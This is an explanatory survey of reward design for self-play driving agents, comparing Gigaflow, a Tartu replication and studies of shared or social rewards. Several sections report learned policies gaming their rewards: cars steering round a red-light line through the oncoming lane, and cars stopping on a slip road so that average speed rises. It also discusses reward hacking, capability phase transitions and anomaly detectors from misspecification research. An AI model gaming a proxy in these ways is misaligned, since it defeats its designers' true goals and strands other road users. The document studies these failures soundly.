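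Because discounting reduces the value of delayed rewards, a car can gain by running a long red light instead of waiting. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* gives this as the reason for limiting red lights to 10 seconds during training. Each car's penalty for running a red light is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Ignoring the risk of a crash, a car with later rewards worth 1 gains by running a 10-second light if its penalty is below 0.033, which is true of about 3% of cars. If the light lasted a minute, the threshold would rise to 0.18 and 18% of cars would gain. In tests, the trained cars also coped with red lights longer than any they had met in training.

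Without the penalty, cars would have little reason to obey these lights, because Gigaflow gives each light its own random timing and a green light doesn't guarantee that crossing traffic has a red one. The lights in the 2020 experiments did coordinate traffic, so cars could benefit from obeying them.

### What more training changed

Gigaflow's cars learned to take turns where lanes merge, to negotiate junctions without lights and to clear some traffic jams. One test blocked all but one lane of a highway, so cars from several lanes had to merge into the open one. After 100 million steps of experience, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After 5 billion, they could merge, but those in the leftmost lane usually failed to get through. After 100 billion, every car got through reliably. The reward was the same throughout, so the earlier failures were due to too little training.

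Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the policy on CARLA and on nuPlan and Waymax, two benchmarks built from recorded traffic. The policy achieved the best overall score on all three without training on any human driving. On nuPlan it had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios. By their own analysis, nine were unavoidable because of faults in the setup or sensor data, four involved pedestrians who did not react, and two followed another vehicle's traffic-light violation. On Waymax they judged only 5 of 187 collisions to be avoidable and the policy's fault.

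In a long simulation of self-play, cars averaged over 3 million km between incidents, counting collisions and departures from the road. American drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. The simulated cars had an easier task, because every other driver was a copy of the same policy with cautious reward weights. The simulator also removed some of the random variation in the cars' movements and made each neighbour look slightly larger than it was. The result shows that these cars drive safely with one another, but it is weaker evidence of how they would drive among people.

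### A second attempt in Tartu

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, published in August 2026 by three researchers at the University of Tartu, describes an attempt to repeat this approach on a detailed map of their city. They used the open-source simulator PufferDrive and placed 32 cars at a time in an area 200 metres square. Most of the cars drove, a few were parked, and pedestrians crossed the road on fixed paths.

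Their reward follows Gigaflow's in most respects, but the amounts differ:

| Event | Gigaflow | Tartu |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint | +1 | +0.25 |
| Crossing a red light | 0 to −1 | 0 to −1 |
| Hitting a vehicle at 10 m/s | −1 to −4 | 0 to −2 |
| Leaving the road at 10 m/s | 0 to −3 | 0 to −2 |
| Driving against the lane at 10 m/s, per second | up to −0.28 | up to −0.25 |
| Reversing, per second | up to −0.0075 | no term |
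| Failing to give way | no term | no term |

The Tartu reward also includes small amounts for keeping to the lane and moving forward, and a penalty of up to 0.01 per step for hard braking, acceleration or cornering. At 10 steps per second, ten seconds of harsh driving can add up to the same penalty as running a red light.

For the tests, the researchers set every weight to its maximum. The penalty for running a red light then equaled the reward for reaching four waypoints. The penalty for a crash at 10 m/s equaled the reward for eight waypoints, the most that a car's route could contain in training. A low penalty for running red lights therefore can't explain the violations that followed.

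The researchers trained two neural networks, and the Transformer, a design that weighs every observed object against the others, completed more of its routes. On CARLA's standard test routes it scored 29 out of 100, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. Its violation rates on the benchmark were 2.20 for red lights and 0.73 for stop signs, while Gigaflow's were 0.01 and 0.00.

### Red lights, stop signs and stand-offs

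The researchers watched recordings of 110 red-light violations. In about 84% of them, the light turned red after the car had crossed the stop line. The training reward penalised a car only if it touched the line while the light was red, and these cars had learned that rule. The CARLA benchmark also counts a violation if the car has crossed the line but is not fully inside the junction when the light turns red.

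In the remaining 16%, roughly 18 violations, the car moved into the oncoming lane and drove round the line. The line covers only the lane that enters the junction, so the car avoids the red-light penalty, but it does lose reward for facing the wrong way. If the simulator compares the car's heading with the direction of the lane it is in, the car would lose about 0.5 for two seconds there at the highest weight, half the penalty for crossing the red line. In training, half of the cars would have lost 0.05 or less.

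The researchers also reviewed 117 stop-sign violations. In 62%, the car had nobody to yield to. These cars broke CARLA's rule but drove as intended, because the researchers treat stop lines as yield signs. In another 24%, the car stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the other 14%, it failed to stop and caused a dangerous situation.

On some routes, a car pulled out to overtake while another was coming towards it, and both braked in time but then stayed where they were. On others, the car stopped halfway round a tight turn although it had room to finish. Together these two problems blocked the cars in 17% of runs. Traffic in CARLA follows scripts, so a car that has learned to rely on the other car to clear the way may wait indefinitely.

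Sorted by cause, the failures look like this:

| Failure | Share | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Light turned red after the car crossed the line | about 84% of 110 | Training and test define the offence differently |
| Car went round the red line | about 16% of 110 | Probable loophole |
| No stop at a sign with nobody to yield to | 62% of 117 | Designers and benchmark want different things |
| Stop before or after the sign | 24% of 117 | No term for where to stop |
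| Dangerous failure to stop | 14% of 117 | Training failure or reliance on others to yield |
| Stand-off while overtaking | part of the 17% of runs with a blocked car | Partners that do not resolve the conflict |
| Stop in a tight turn | part of the same 17% | Turns unlike those on the training map |

The causes need different remedies. Matching the training rule to CARLA's might remove most of the red-light violations without making the cars safer in Tartu. The researchers propose adding a penalty for driving through a junction while its light is red, which would also apply to a car that avoids the line.

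Collisions were rarer than one might expect from these violations. Across three sets of CARLA routes, the Transformer had 15 collisions with vehicles and one with a pedestrian. Two of the 15 happened because it failed to yield at a four-way stop, and three because it was in the oncoming lane while overtaking.

### Similar rewards, different violations

The Tartu researchers find it interesting that Gigaflow incurred so few red-light violations, because as far as they know it used a very similar reward. The amounts in the table also make this result surprising. A waypoint earns four times as much in Gigaflow, while the maximum penalty for a red light is the same, so its cars have a weaker incentive to stop relative to their goals. The penalty for driving against the lane doesn't explain the difference either, because at 10 m/s it averages about 0.08 per second in both reward schemes.

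Differences in training may explain more. Gigaflow's networks have about ten times as many parameters as the Tartu Transformer, and its cars accumulated 9,500 years of driving, compared with 57 for the Tartu cars. Gigaflow also trained on altered versions of CARLA's maps, while the Tartu cars had never trained on those junctions.

Scale alone doesn't easily explain the detours round the line, though, because more training doesn't remove a loophole. Gigaflow may not have had the loophole, perhaps because its code checks a wider line or the whole junction. Or waiting may yield a higher return than a detour in both systems, in which case the Tartu detours are training failures that longer training could remove. Comparing the two returns would show which explanation is right.

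The same caution applies to stop signs. The main text of the Gigaflow paper lists penalties for running red lights or stop signs, but its appendix defines one only for crossing a stop line at a red light. The cars may therefore have stopped at signs because the reward penalised them for driving on, or they may have learned to stop without such a penalty. The Tartu researchers also noticed conflicting claims about stop lines, and couldn't be sure that their reward matched Gigaflow's.

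### Who yields without a give-way term

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* also tests the Transformer on junctions in Tartu. In 63 scenarios, one car approached on a main road and another on a side road with a stop line, timed so that they would collide if neither changed speed. No cars collided, but the car on the side road, which should have given way, did so in only 41% of cases. The car on the main road yielded in the other 59%.

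The researchers then hid the stop lines and ran the same scenarios again. The outcome changed in only one scenario, where the car on the side road began to yield. The cars therefore coordinated successfully, but apparently by using speed, position or some other cue instead of the line. The tests don't show which cue they used.

A car that has learned this convention may be dangerous among human drivers. If cars on the main road usually slow down in training, pulling out from a side road is often safe, but it is much less safe when the other driver expects to have priority. This could account for some of the dangerous stop-sign violations in CARLA. The researchers conclude that their cars rely too heavily on the cooperation of other vehicles.

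The Tartu cars may also not have needed the stop line because they observe the exact positions and speeds of up to 63 nearby objects. Pal and colleagues found that cars depended more on lights and lanes when their sensors were unreliable. The Tartu researchers plan to add hidden objects and detection errors because a real car will have to cope with them. Such errors might make stop lines more useful, though nobody has tested this in the Tartu simulator.

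The car was better at choosing the correct lane for a turn. It started in the wrong lane in 128 scenarios and turned from that lane in only one. It usually changed lanes early for right turns but only 1 to 3 seconds before left turns. The reward has no term for turning lanes, so the car probably changed lanes because turning across another lane risks a crash.

At crosswalks, the car's behaviour depended on whether the pedestrian was moving. When a pedestrian stood waiting, the car stopped in 39% of 64 scenarios. When the pedestrian was walking across, the car stopped before the crosswalk in 14% of cases, passed behind the pedestrian in 71%, and crossed in front of them in 15%. The researchers count the first two groups as yielding, which gives 85%. But passing behind someone can be simple collision avoidance, and it requires much less of the driver than stopping to let a waiting person cross.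 These pedestrians also followed fixed paths, so they couldn't hesitate or step back as a car approached.

Some of these rules are harder to add to the reward than others. The researchers suggest penalising a car that passes a pedestrian who is waiting to cross. Penalising a car that fails to yield at a stop line would require a general way to determine whether it yielded, and they have not yet found one.

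### One policy with many driving styles

Both Gigaflow and the Tartu simulator use reward conditioning, in which each car observes its own reward weights, so the shared network can learn to drive under many different rewards. A designer can change the driving style after training by entering new weights. In Gigaflow, lowering the red-light weight makes a car more likely to run red lights.

Training alongside varied drivers also stops cars from relying on one predictable kind of partner. A car can't see its neighbour's crash weight, so it has to watch how the neighbour moves. But the method doesn't guarantee variety in every respect. When Cusumano-Towner and colleagues compared routes driven under 200 random sets of weights, the preferred position within the lane explained the most variation. The crash weight was not among the six most influential settings.

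The Tartu researchers checked whether different reward weights changed how cars drove during the last tenth of training. Cars with very low penalties for leaving the road left it more often, but raising the weight above 0.25 brought no further improvement. Setting a preferred lane position also had the intended effect, except that cars told to keep far to the right often lacked the room to do so.

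The main risk is that cars with low crash weights endanger the rest of the traffic, because a careful driver can't always avoid a careless one. Cars with crash weights below 0.1 make up about a tenth of the total, so about 1% of pairs consist of two such cars, but these pairs accounted for 8% of collisions. In total, 49% of collisions involved a car with a weight that low, although only about 19% of pairs include one. When one car had a low weight, the other's weight made little difference.

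The two reward formulas treat careless drivers differently. With a crash weight C and a speed v in metres per second, the penalties are:

- Tartu: C(1 + 0.1v)
- Gigaflow: C + 0.1v

At 10 m/s, a Tartu car with a weight of 0.05 loses only 0.1 for a crash, less than half of what it earns for a waypoint. One car in eight has a weight so low that it loses less for a crash at that speed than it earns for a waypoint. A crash ends a car's run only if its weight is at least 0.5, so cars with lower weights can keep collecting rewards after crashing. In Gigaflow, the speed-based part of the penalty applies in full to every car, so even one with a weight of zero loses 1 for a crash at 10 m/s.

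Designers can expose cars to bad driving without rewarding it. Gigaflow makes up to 5% of road users occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply at random. It leaves these road users' experience out of training, so the policy learns to deal with their mistakes but not to make them.

The choice of weights after training also carries a risk, because the network may have had little direct practice with that combination. The Tartu tests set all the weights to their maximum, but during training fewer than one car in a million would have had all six main penalty and lane weights in the top tenth of their ranges. The network may still handle this combination well. For its long self-play test, Gigaflow used maximum weights for crashing, leaving the road and running red lights, but middling weights for comfort and lane position.

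### A simpler reward with some human driving

Even a small amount of human driving data can change the conventions that cars learn. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) used a newer version of PufferDrive and a reward with only three values: 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. They object that Gigaflow needed nine individually tuned reward terms, while Cusumano-Towner and colleagues describe Gigaflow's reward as minimalistic.

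With the simple reward alone, cars collided in 1.0% of self-play tests. When one car drove among recorded human traffic, it collided in 2.7% of tests and was at fault in 2.1% of tests. It drove fast, swerved and squeezed through narrow gaps. Cornelisse and colleagues attribute the fast driving to discounting, since the reward has no time penalty.

They then trained a separate network to copy 30 minutes of human driving, and penalised the self-play policy for choosing actions differently from that network. At-fault collisions fell to 0.7%, and to 0.6% with three hours of human driving. In the videos, the cars left more room, cut in less and yielded more at junctions. The average trip took 64 steps instead of 38. The share of crashes above 15 mph fell from 23.3% to 2.0%.

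The improvement had limits. With 30 minutes of data, the share of tests in which a car left the road rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. In 200 especially difficult scenarios, the at-fault collision rate was still between 2.1% and 2.8%. The recorded drivers followed their original paths whatever the test car did, so they couldn't take advantage of its yielding or make room for it.

Other papers give reasons to expect self-play traffic to differ from human traffic. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) points out that self-play has succeeded mostly in games where one player's gain is another's loss, which describes driving poorly. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that cars trained only to maximise reward may behave unpredictably around people, and uses a large model of human driving to guide them. *SHRED* (2026) keeps human data out of training but gives cars, cyclists and pedestrians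 different rewards, goals and movement models, whereas Gigaflow uses the same movement model for all of them.

Self-play may not always improve on simpler training either. *DriveZero* (2026) compared a policy that controlled one car with versions that also controlled up to ten of its neighbours. The self-play versions averaged 92.2 to 93.1 over six evaluations and were not consistently better than the single-car policy, although they trained for twice as many updates.

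## Rewards that include other cars' outcomes

A car that maximises its own return has no reason to give way when only the other driver benefits. The usual remedy is to add a share of the other cars' rewards to its own:

Rᵢ = (1 − w)rᵢ + w r₋ᵢ

Here rᵢ is the car's own reward, r₋ᵢ is the total reward of the other cars, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. Many driving papers write the same mixture with an angle φ:

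Rᵢ = rᵢ cos φ + r₋ᵢ sin φ

Psychologists call this angle a person's social value orientation. At 0° a car counts only its own reward, at 45° it counts everyone's equally, and at 90° it ignores its own. In between, one unit of the others' reward is worth tan φ units of the car's own, so tan φ = w/(1 − w). According to the journal version of a merging study by Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2022), Schwarting and colleagues were the first to use the angle for autonomous cars, in a game-theoretic model without reinforcement learning.

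### The weight at which a car gives way

In the earlier merging case, a highway car can lose 3 seconds by slowing down and save a merging car 20. If each second of delay reduces either car's reward by the same amount, giving way increases the highway car's combined reward when 20 sin φ is greater than 3 cos φ. This happens when tan φ is above 0.15, which means an angle above about 8.5° or a weight w above 0.13.

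Traffic behind the highway car raises the threshold. If k followers also lose 3 seconds each, the others' net gain is 20 − 3k, and the condition becomes

tan φ > 3/(20 − 3k)

| Followers | Others' net gain | Smallest angle | Smallest w | Net gain for all cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 s | 8.5° | 0.13 | 17 s |
| 3 | 11 s | 15° | 0.21 | 8 s |
| 5 | 5 s | 31° | 0.38 | 2 s |
| 6 | 2 s | 56° | 0.60 | −1 s |
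| 7 | −1 s | none | none | −4 s |

At 45° the car gives way exactly when doing so reduces the total delay. At a smaller angle it sometimes fails to give way when that would reduce the total delay, and at a larger one it sometimes gives way even though that increases the total delay, as with six followers at 60°.

The threshold also depends on how the designer calculates r₋ᵢ. If r₋ᵢ includes only the merging car, the highway car gives way at 8.5°, however many cars are queued behind it. If r₋ᵢ is the average over the other cars rather than the sum, the angle needed for the highway car to give way with three followers rises from 15° to 47°. An angle of 30° may therefore produce different behaviour in different studies.

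### Making room for a merging car

In *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving* (2021), Toghi, Valiente and colleagues tested the angle form on a simulated highway with 4 learning cars and 20 simulated human drivers. One vehicle had to merge from a slip road. Vehicles could not stop, so if it failed to merge, it hit the barrier at the end of the slip road.

The reward weights the outcomes of other learning cars and human drivers separately. Human drivers failed to merge in most episodes when the learning cars were rewarded only for their own outcomes or only for those of learning cars. Merging usually succeeded when the reward weighted both groups equally. Typically, one learning car slowed and changed lane to open a gap while the others accelerated.

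A further test made only one of the four cars altruistic:

| Altruistic cars | Failed merges | Episodes with a crash | Average distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of four | 74.4% | 74.5% | 268.5 m |
| All four | 12.2% | 12.8% | 334.4 m |

The lone altruist's failure is unsurprising, because Toghi and colleagues designed the scenario so that no car could make room alone. It still shows that a policy that works when every car follows it may achieve little when only one does.

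The reward also includes a bonus of 0.5 for a successful merge, which has about ten times as much influence as the other terms. A selfish car receives no share of another vehicle's bonus, because sin 0° is zero, so the experiment compares cars rewarded for the merge with cars that are not. It shows that cars can learn a coordinated manoeuvre when they are rewarded specifically for its result, but it is weaker evidence that they would learn one from a general concern for other cars' speed.

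The study also defined the best angle as the one with the lowest equally weighted sum of crashes and failed merges, and found it between the selfish and selfless extremes. Nearly every failed merge was also a crash, so this sum largely counts the same event twice.

The simulated human drivers were fairly cautious. In *Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles*, Valiente, Toghi and colleagues (2022) extended the work to motorway exits and more aggressive drivers, and concluded that coordination matters more as traffic becomes more aggressive. They added a filter that removes high-risk actions, because a manoeuvre that depends on cooperation can end in a crash if cooperation fails.

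### Learning how much to share

A designer can let the training algorithm adjust the angle instead of fixing it by hand. Coordinated policy optimisation (CoPO), the method in *Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization* (2021), mixes each car's reward with the average reward of its neighbours. It changes the mixture during training to raise the reward of the whole population.

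A car's own reward covers only progress towards its destination and how its episode ends. Cars that arrive, crash or leave the road remain in place for two seconds as obstacles, and new cars keep entering. A crash therefore delays cars that were not involved in it. Including the neighbours' rewards in a car's objective makes that objective reflect part of the delay.

The paper reports that negotiation and other social behaviour emerged at a junction without traffic lights. However, Gigaflow's cars also learned to negotiate at such junctions while maximising only their own returns, so the shared reward may not have caused the negotiation.

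### Choosing a route

Cars can also delay one another through the routes they choose. In *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025) rewarded each learning car for a short journey and penalised it for the delay it caused others. They measured that delay by rerunning the simulation without the car, much as in a difference reward.

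The first network had 22 drivers and two routes. The shorter route had a yield sign, but everyone did best if they all took it. Ten of the human drivers then switched to learning cars. With three algorithms, a reward that counted every driver's delay cut the learning cars' average journey from 62–66 seconds to 58–59. The remaining human drivers' average fell from 64–70 seconds to 51–52.

Psarou and colleagues checked all 1,024 combinations of the ten cars' choices and found that the only equilibrium was for every car to take the shorter route, even when each counted only its own time. The cars therefore did not have to sacrifice anything to take it, and the selfish cars' longer journeys were a training failure that the extra penalty helped to correct.

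The paper also argues that the penalty leaves the equilibria unchanged. The argument depends on the assumption that whichever route is quicker for a car is also better for the other drivers. If the quicker route instead delays the other drivers, a penalty large enough to stop cars from choosing it must change the equilibrium.

A second experiment used the real road network of Saint-Arnoult, where the best routes for individuals differ from the best routes for the group. It had 111 drivers, including ten learning cars, and put a much smaller weight on the penalty.

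| Total travel time | Own time only | With delay to all drivers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten learning cars | 1,855.1 s | 1,847.9 s | −7.2 s |
| All drivers | 27,493.9 s | 27,488.8 s | −5.1 s |

The overall saving is about 0.02%, and the standard deviation of the total with selfish cars was 15.6 seconds, so this is weak evidence of any benefit to the system. Subtracting the first row from the second shows that the human drivers together lost about 2 seconds. Six learning cars arrived sooner and four later, and one car's gain of 7.1 seconds accounts for most of the group's improvement.

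### Whose action earned the reward?

Sharing a reward adds the noise described earlier, which comes from other cars' actions. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and there is some evidence of it in simulated traffic.

In *Scalable Multiagent Driving Policies For Reducing Traffic Congestion*, Cui, Macke and colleagues (2021) trained a single controller for up to 30 cars in a simulation of the I-696 highway in Michigan. The reward was the number of vehicles leaving the road at each step. After training, 367 vehicles left per hour, compared with 937 when simulated humans drove every car. Training a controller only for cars near the junction raised the figure to 1,013.

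Cui and colleagues explain that most vehicles' progress depended more on their own driving than on the controller, which made the controller's reward very noisy. They also blame the huge number of possible joint actions and the long delay before an action affects the reward. Restricting control to the junction eases all three problems, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of credit assignment.

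One way to reduce the problem is to penalise an individual car when it is clearly responsible. In *Interaction-aware Decision Making with Adaptive Strategies under Merging Scenarios* (2019), a car loses 5 if it makes another brake hard. Each sudden brake within 50 metres of the merge point also takes 1 from a joint reward, not from any individual car's, because the paper treats poor traffic flow as everyone's responsibility. Finishing earns between 5 and 20 depending on the type of driver, so forcing one hard brake cancels between a quarter and all of that reward.

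### Free-riding and standing still

A car may leave the sacrifice to others and still share the benefit. Suppose several highway cars could each open a gap by losing 3 seconds, and one gap is enough to save the merging car 20 seconds. With tan φ = 0.5, the gap is worth 10 seconds to each car, so each would open one if no other car did, but its reward is higher if another car does.

If n identical cars choose independently whether to open a gap, opening one and holding back are equally good when the chance that none of the others acts is 0.3. The chance that no car opens a gap is then 0.3 raised to the power n/(n − 1), so help becomes less likely as the number of potential helpers grows. That chance is 9% with two cars, 20% with four and 26% with ten. None of these driving studies tests this effect directly, and Toghi and colleagues' scenario largely rules it out because it requires all the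 learning cars to help.

Cui and colleagues observed a car earning reward from other vehicles' movement while not moving itself. In a smaller simulation with a 700-metre highway, one in ten vehicles on the main road was a learning car that made its own decisions. The reward penalised the car for its own time and increased with the average speed of all vehicles.

| Weight on own time | Weight on average speed | Bonus for leaving | Vehicles leaving per hour | Average speed |
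|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers only | | | 1,558 | 7.3 m/s |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1,750 | 16.0 m/s |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 20 | 1,797 | 16.0 m/s |
| 0 | 1 | 20 | 1,745 | 13.1 m/s |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 271 | 1.5 m/s |

In the last row, a learning car stopped and let merging cars pass at full speed, which increased the speed-based reward. The stopped car blocked the highway behind it, and traffic moved far more slowly than it did with human drivers.

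The flaw is that a car stops receiving rewards when it leaves. Until then, it receives one at every half-second step. If all vehicles travel at the same speed, a faster trip brings larger rewards but fewer of them, so the total is the same at any speed. In units of average speed, crossing the 700 metres brings a total reward of 1,400. A car that stays for all 2,000 steps while traffic averages 1.54 m/s receives 3,080.

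Without discounting, stopping is therefore a loophole in the reward. Cui and colleagues describe it as a local optimum in which training became trapped, which would be correct with enough discounting. At γ = 0.999, a stationary car's return is about equal to that of a car crossing at 15 m/s. A bonus for leaving solved the problem, whichever explanation is right.

The best result came from a small shared component. But each row reports the best of three training runs, and Cui and colleagues mention high variance during training, so the gap between 1,750 and 1,797 may not be reliable.

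### Too much yielding

Two cars that are each rewarded only for the other's outcome can end up waiting for each other, as Geary and Gouk's merging game showed. Simulated cars with a shared reward have also waited excessively, though sharing the reward may not have caused this.

Gujgiczer and Szabó (2026), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning-based Control in a Yield-sign Controlled Intersection*, gave each of four learning cars the average of all four rewards. Cars trained with a deep Q-network still drove selfishly, and at best 17% of episodes were free of collisions. One step at high speed earned as much as reaching the destination, and averaging the rewards did not correct this weighting.

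Cars trained with PPO avoided collisions in 62% of episodes, sometimes by not entering the junction. On average, 2.05 of the four cars arrived. If every car had arrived in the collision-free episodes, the average would have been at least 2.48, so some cars in those episodes neither crashed nor arrived. A collision penalty five times the arrival reward could produce this caution even without shared rewards. Tanner's cars similarly halted while maximising their own returns.

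Gujgiczer and Szabó later introduced the task in stages and gave each car a reward made up of half its own and half the group average. Collision-free episodes rose to 81% and arrivals to 3.14. They also changed the network and the reward weights, so the improvement can't be attributed to the new reward mixture alone.

### Benefits for most cars and losses for a few

In Toghi and colleagues' merging study, the car that opened the gap also slowed the vehicles behind it. Both human-driven and learning cars travelled farther on average than when the learning cars were selfish, but the cars directly behind could still have done worse. The four slower cars in Saint-Arnoult are more direct evidence that some cars do worse, though each lost less than 2 seconds.

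Psarou and colleagues' formula could in principle favour delaying one driver much more severely to spare others. To limit extreme values, it passes each driver's delay through the hyperbolic tangent, a function that levels off at 1. If times are in seconds, as in the paper's tables, a delay of 1 second counts as 0.76 and a delay of 30 seconds as almost exactly 1. Delaying one driver for 30 seconds therefore incurs a smaller penalty than delaying two drivers for 1 second each, which adds up to 1.52. The paper does not report such a case in its experiments.

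### A faster highway with a blocked slip road

The clearest case of a car being sacrificed under a group reward is in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022). The paper studies learners that maximise a proxy, a measure that stands in for the true objective. In one task, a learned policy controlled a car joining a highway among simulated human drivers. The true objective was a short average commute, but the reward was the average speed of all the cars.

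Pan and colleagues trained neural networks of different sizes. With smaller networks, the car merged, but with larger ones it stopped on the slip road, blocking any cars behind it from merging. Average speed rose because the highway traffic no longer had to slow for the car. Average commute time also rose because the stopped car made no progress.

Both averages can rise together. For example, suppose 20 cars on a 1 km highway drive at 25 m/s, but a merging car would slow everyone to 22 m/s.

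| | Car merges | Car waits 300 s |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed | 22 m/s | 23.8 m/s |
| Highway cars' travel time | 45.5 s each | 40 s each |
| Merging car's travel time | 45.5 s | at least 300 s |
| Average travel time | 45.5 s | at least 52.4 s |

A stopped car lowers the average speed only by its own share, here 1/21, no matter how long it waits, but its travel time keeps growing. Average speed therefore greatly understates the harm of leaving one car stranded.

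The smaller network merged sensibly but earned less of the reward it was trained on than the larger network did, so by that measure its training had failed. Pan and colleagues found similar patterns in other tasks when they changed the precision of the learner's actions, the noise in its observations or the length of training. More capable learners often earned more of the proxy reward and less of the true reward.

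Sometimes the behaviour changed abruptly in kind once capability passed a certain level, and the true reward fell sharply. Pan and colleagues call these shifts phase transitions. Such shifts are hard to monitor because tests of smaller networks may not reveal what a larger one will do.

To catch such shifts, they propose an anomaly detection task, which is to determine whether a new policy is behaving abnormally. They supply several simple detectors that compare the new policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. In the merging task, the trusted policy could be a smaller network that merges properly. A large difference would be a reason to inspect the new policy, but it wouldn't prove a fault, since a better driver would also choose different actions.

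Cui and colleagues had found a related loophole a year earlier in their small highway simulation. A central controller rewarded for average speed raised it from 7.3 to 19.3 m/s, but the number of vehicles leaving per hour fell from 1,558 to 1,379. The controller could hold back vehicles waiting to enter, because their speeds did not count until they were on the road. When the controller was rewarded for the number of vehicles leaving instead, 1,804 left per hour at an average of 16.2 m/s.

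### When a good measure stops being good

Average speed is a reasonable measure of ordinary traffic, which makes it a tempting reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses Pan and colleagues' traffic task to define when such a measure fails. It starts from a base policy, which in this task is typical human driving. Average speed is a correlated proxy because higher speeds go with shorter total commuting time under that policy.

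The paper then trains a policy on the proxy and compares its true reward with that of the base policy. If the trained policy gets a lower true reward, this counts as reward hacking, the common name for exploiting a loophole. The policy trained for average speed is an example because it results in a longer total commuting time than typical human driving.

The correlation is weak evidence about behaviour that the base policy rarely produces. Human drivers seldom park on a slip road to help highway traffic, so data from their driving contains few examples of it. Training for high average speed can lead the policy into situations where higher speed no longer goes with shorter commutes. The remedy in *Correlated Proxies* discourages the learner from moving too far from the base policy. Cornelisse and colleagues' penalty for departing from human driving has a similar effect, although they introduced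 it to make self-play cars drive more like people.

Cui and colleagues' average-speed controller would also count as reward hacking if the true objective is the number of vehicles getting through, since it did worse than human drivers. But the definition is lenient, because a policy that slightly improves on human driving passes even if it does so by making the same few drivers wait every day.

### Two ways to block a merging car

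A highway car that doesn't open a gap and a stationary car ahead may look equally selfish to a driver stuck on a slip road. Failing to open a gap can result from a reward that ignores other cars, while stopping can result from a group reward that uses the wrong average.

In the second case, the stationary car isn't selfish under the definition used earlier, because it lengthens its own journey. It isn't cooperative either, because in the example above it saves the highway cars about 109 seconds in total but loses at least 254 seconds itself.

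The two faults need different corrections. Giving more weight to other cars' travel times can make a highway car open a gap if it previously counted only its own. Raising that weight will not move a stopped car that is already rewarded for everyone's average speed, because it is following the group reward correctly. The designer has to replace average speed with travel time and include the cars still waiting to join. That change alone would not make the highway car open a gap, because it would still count only its own travel time.
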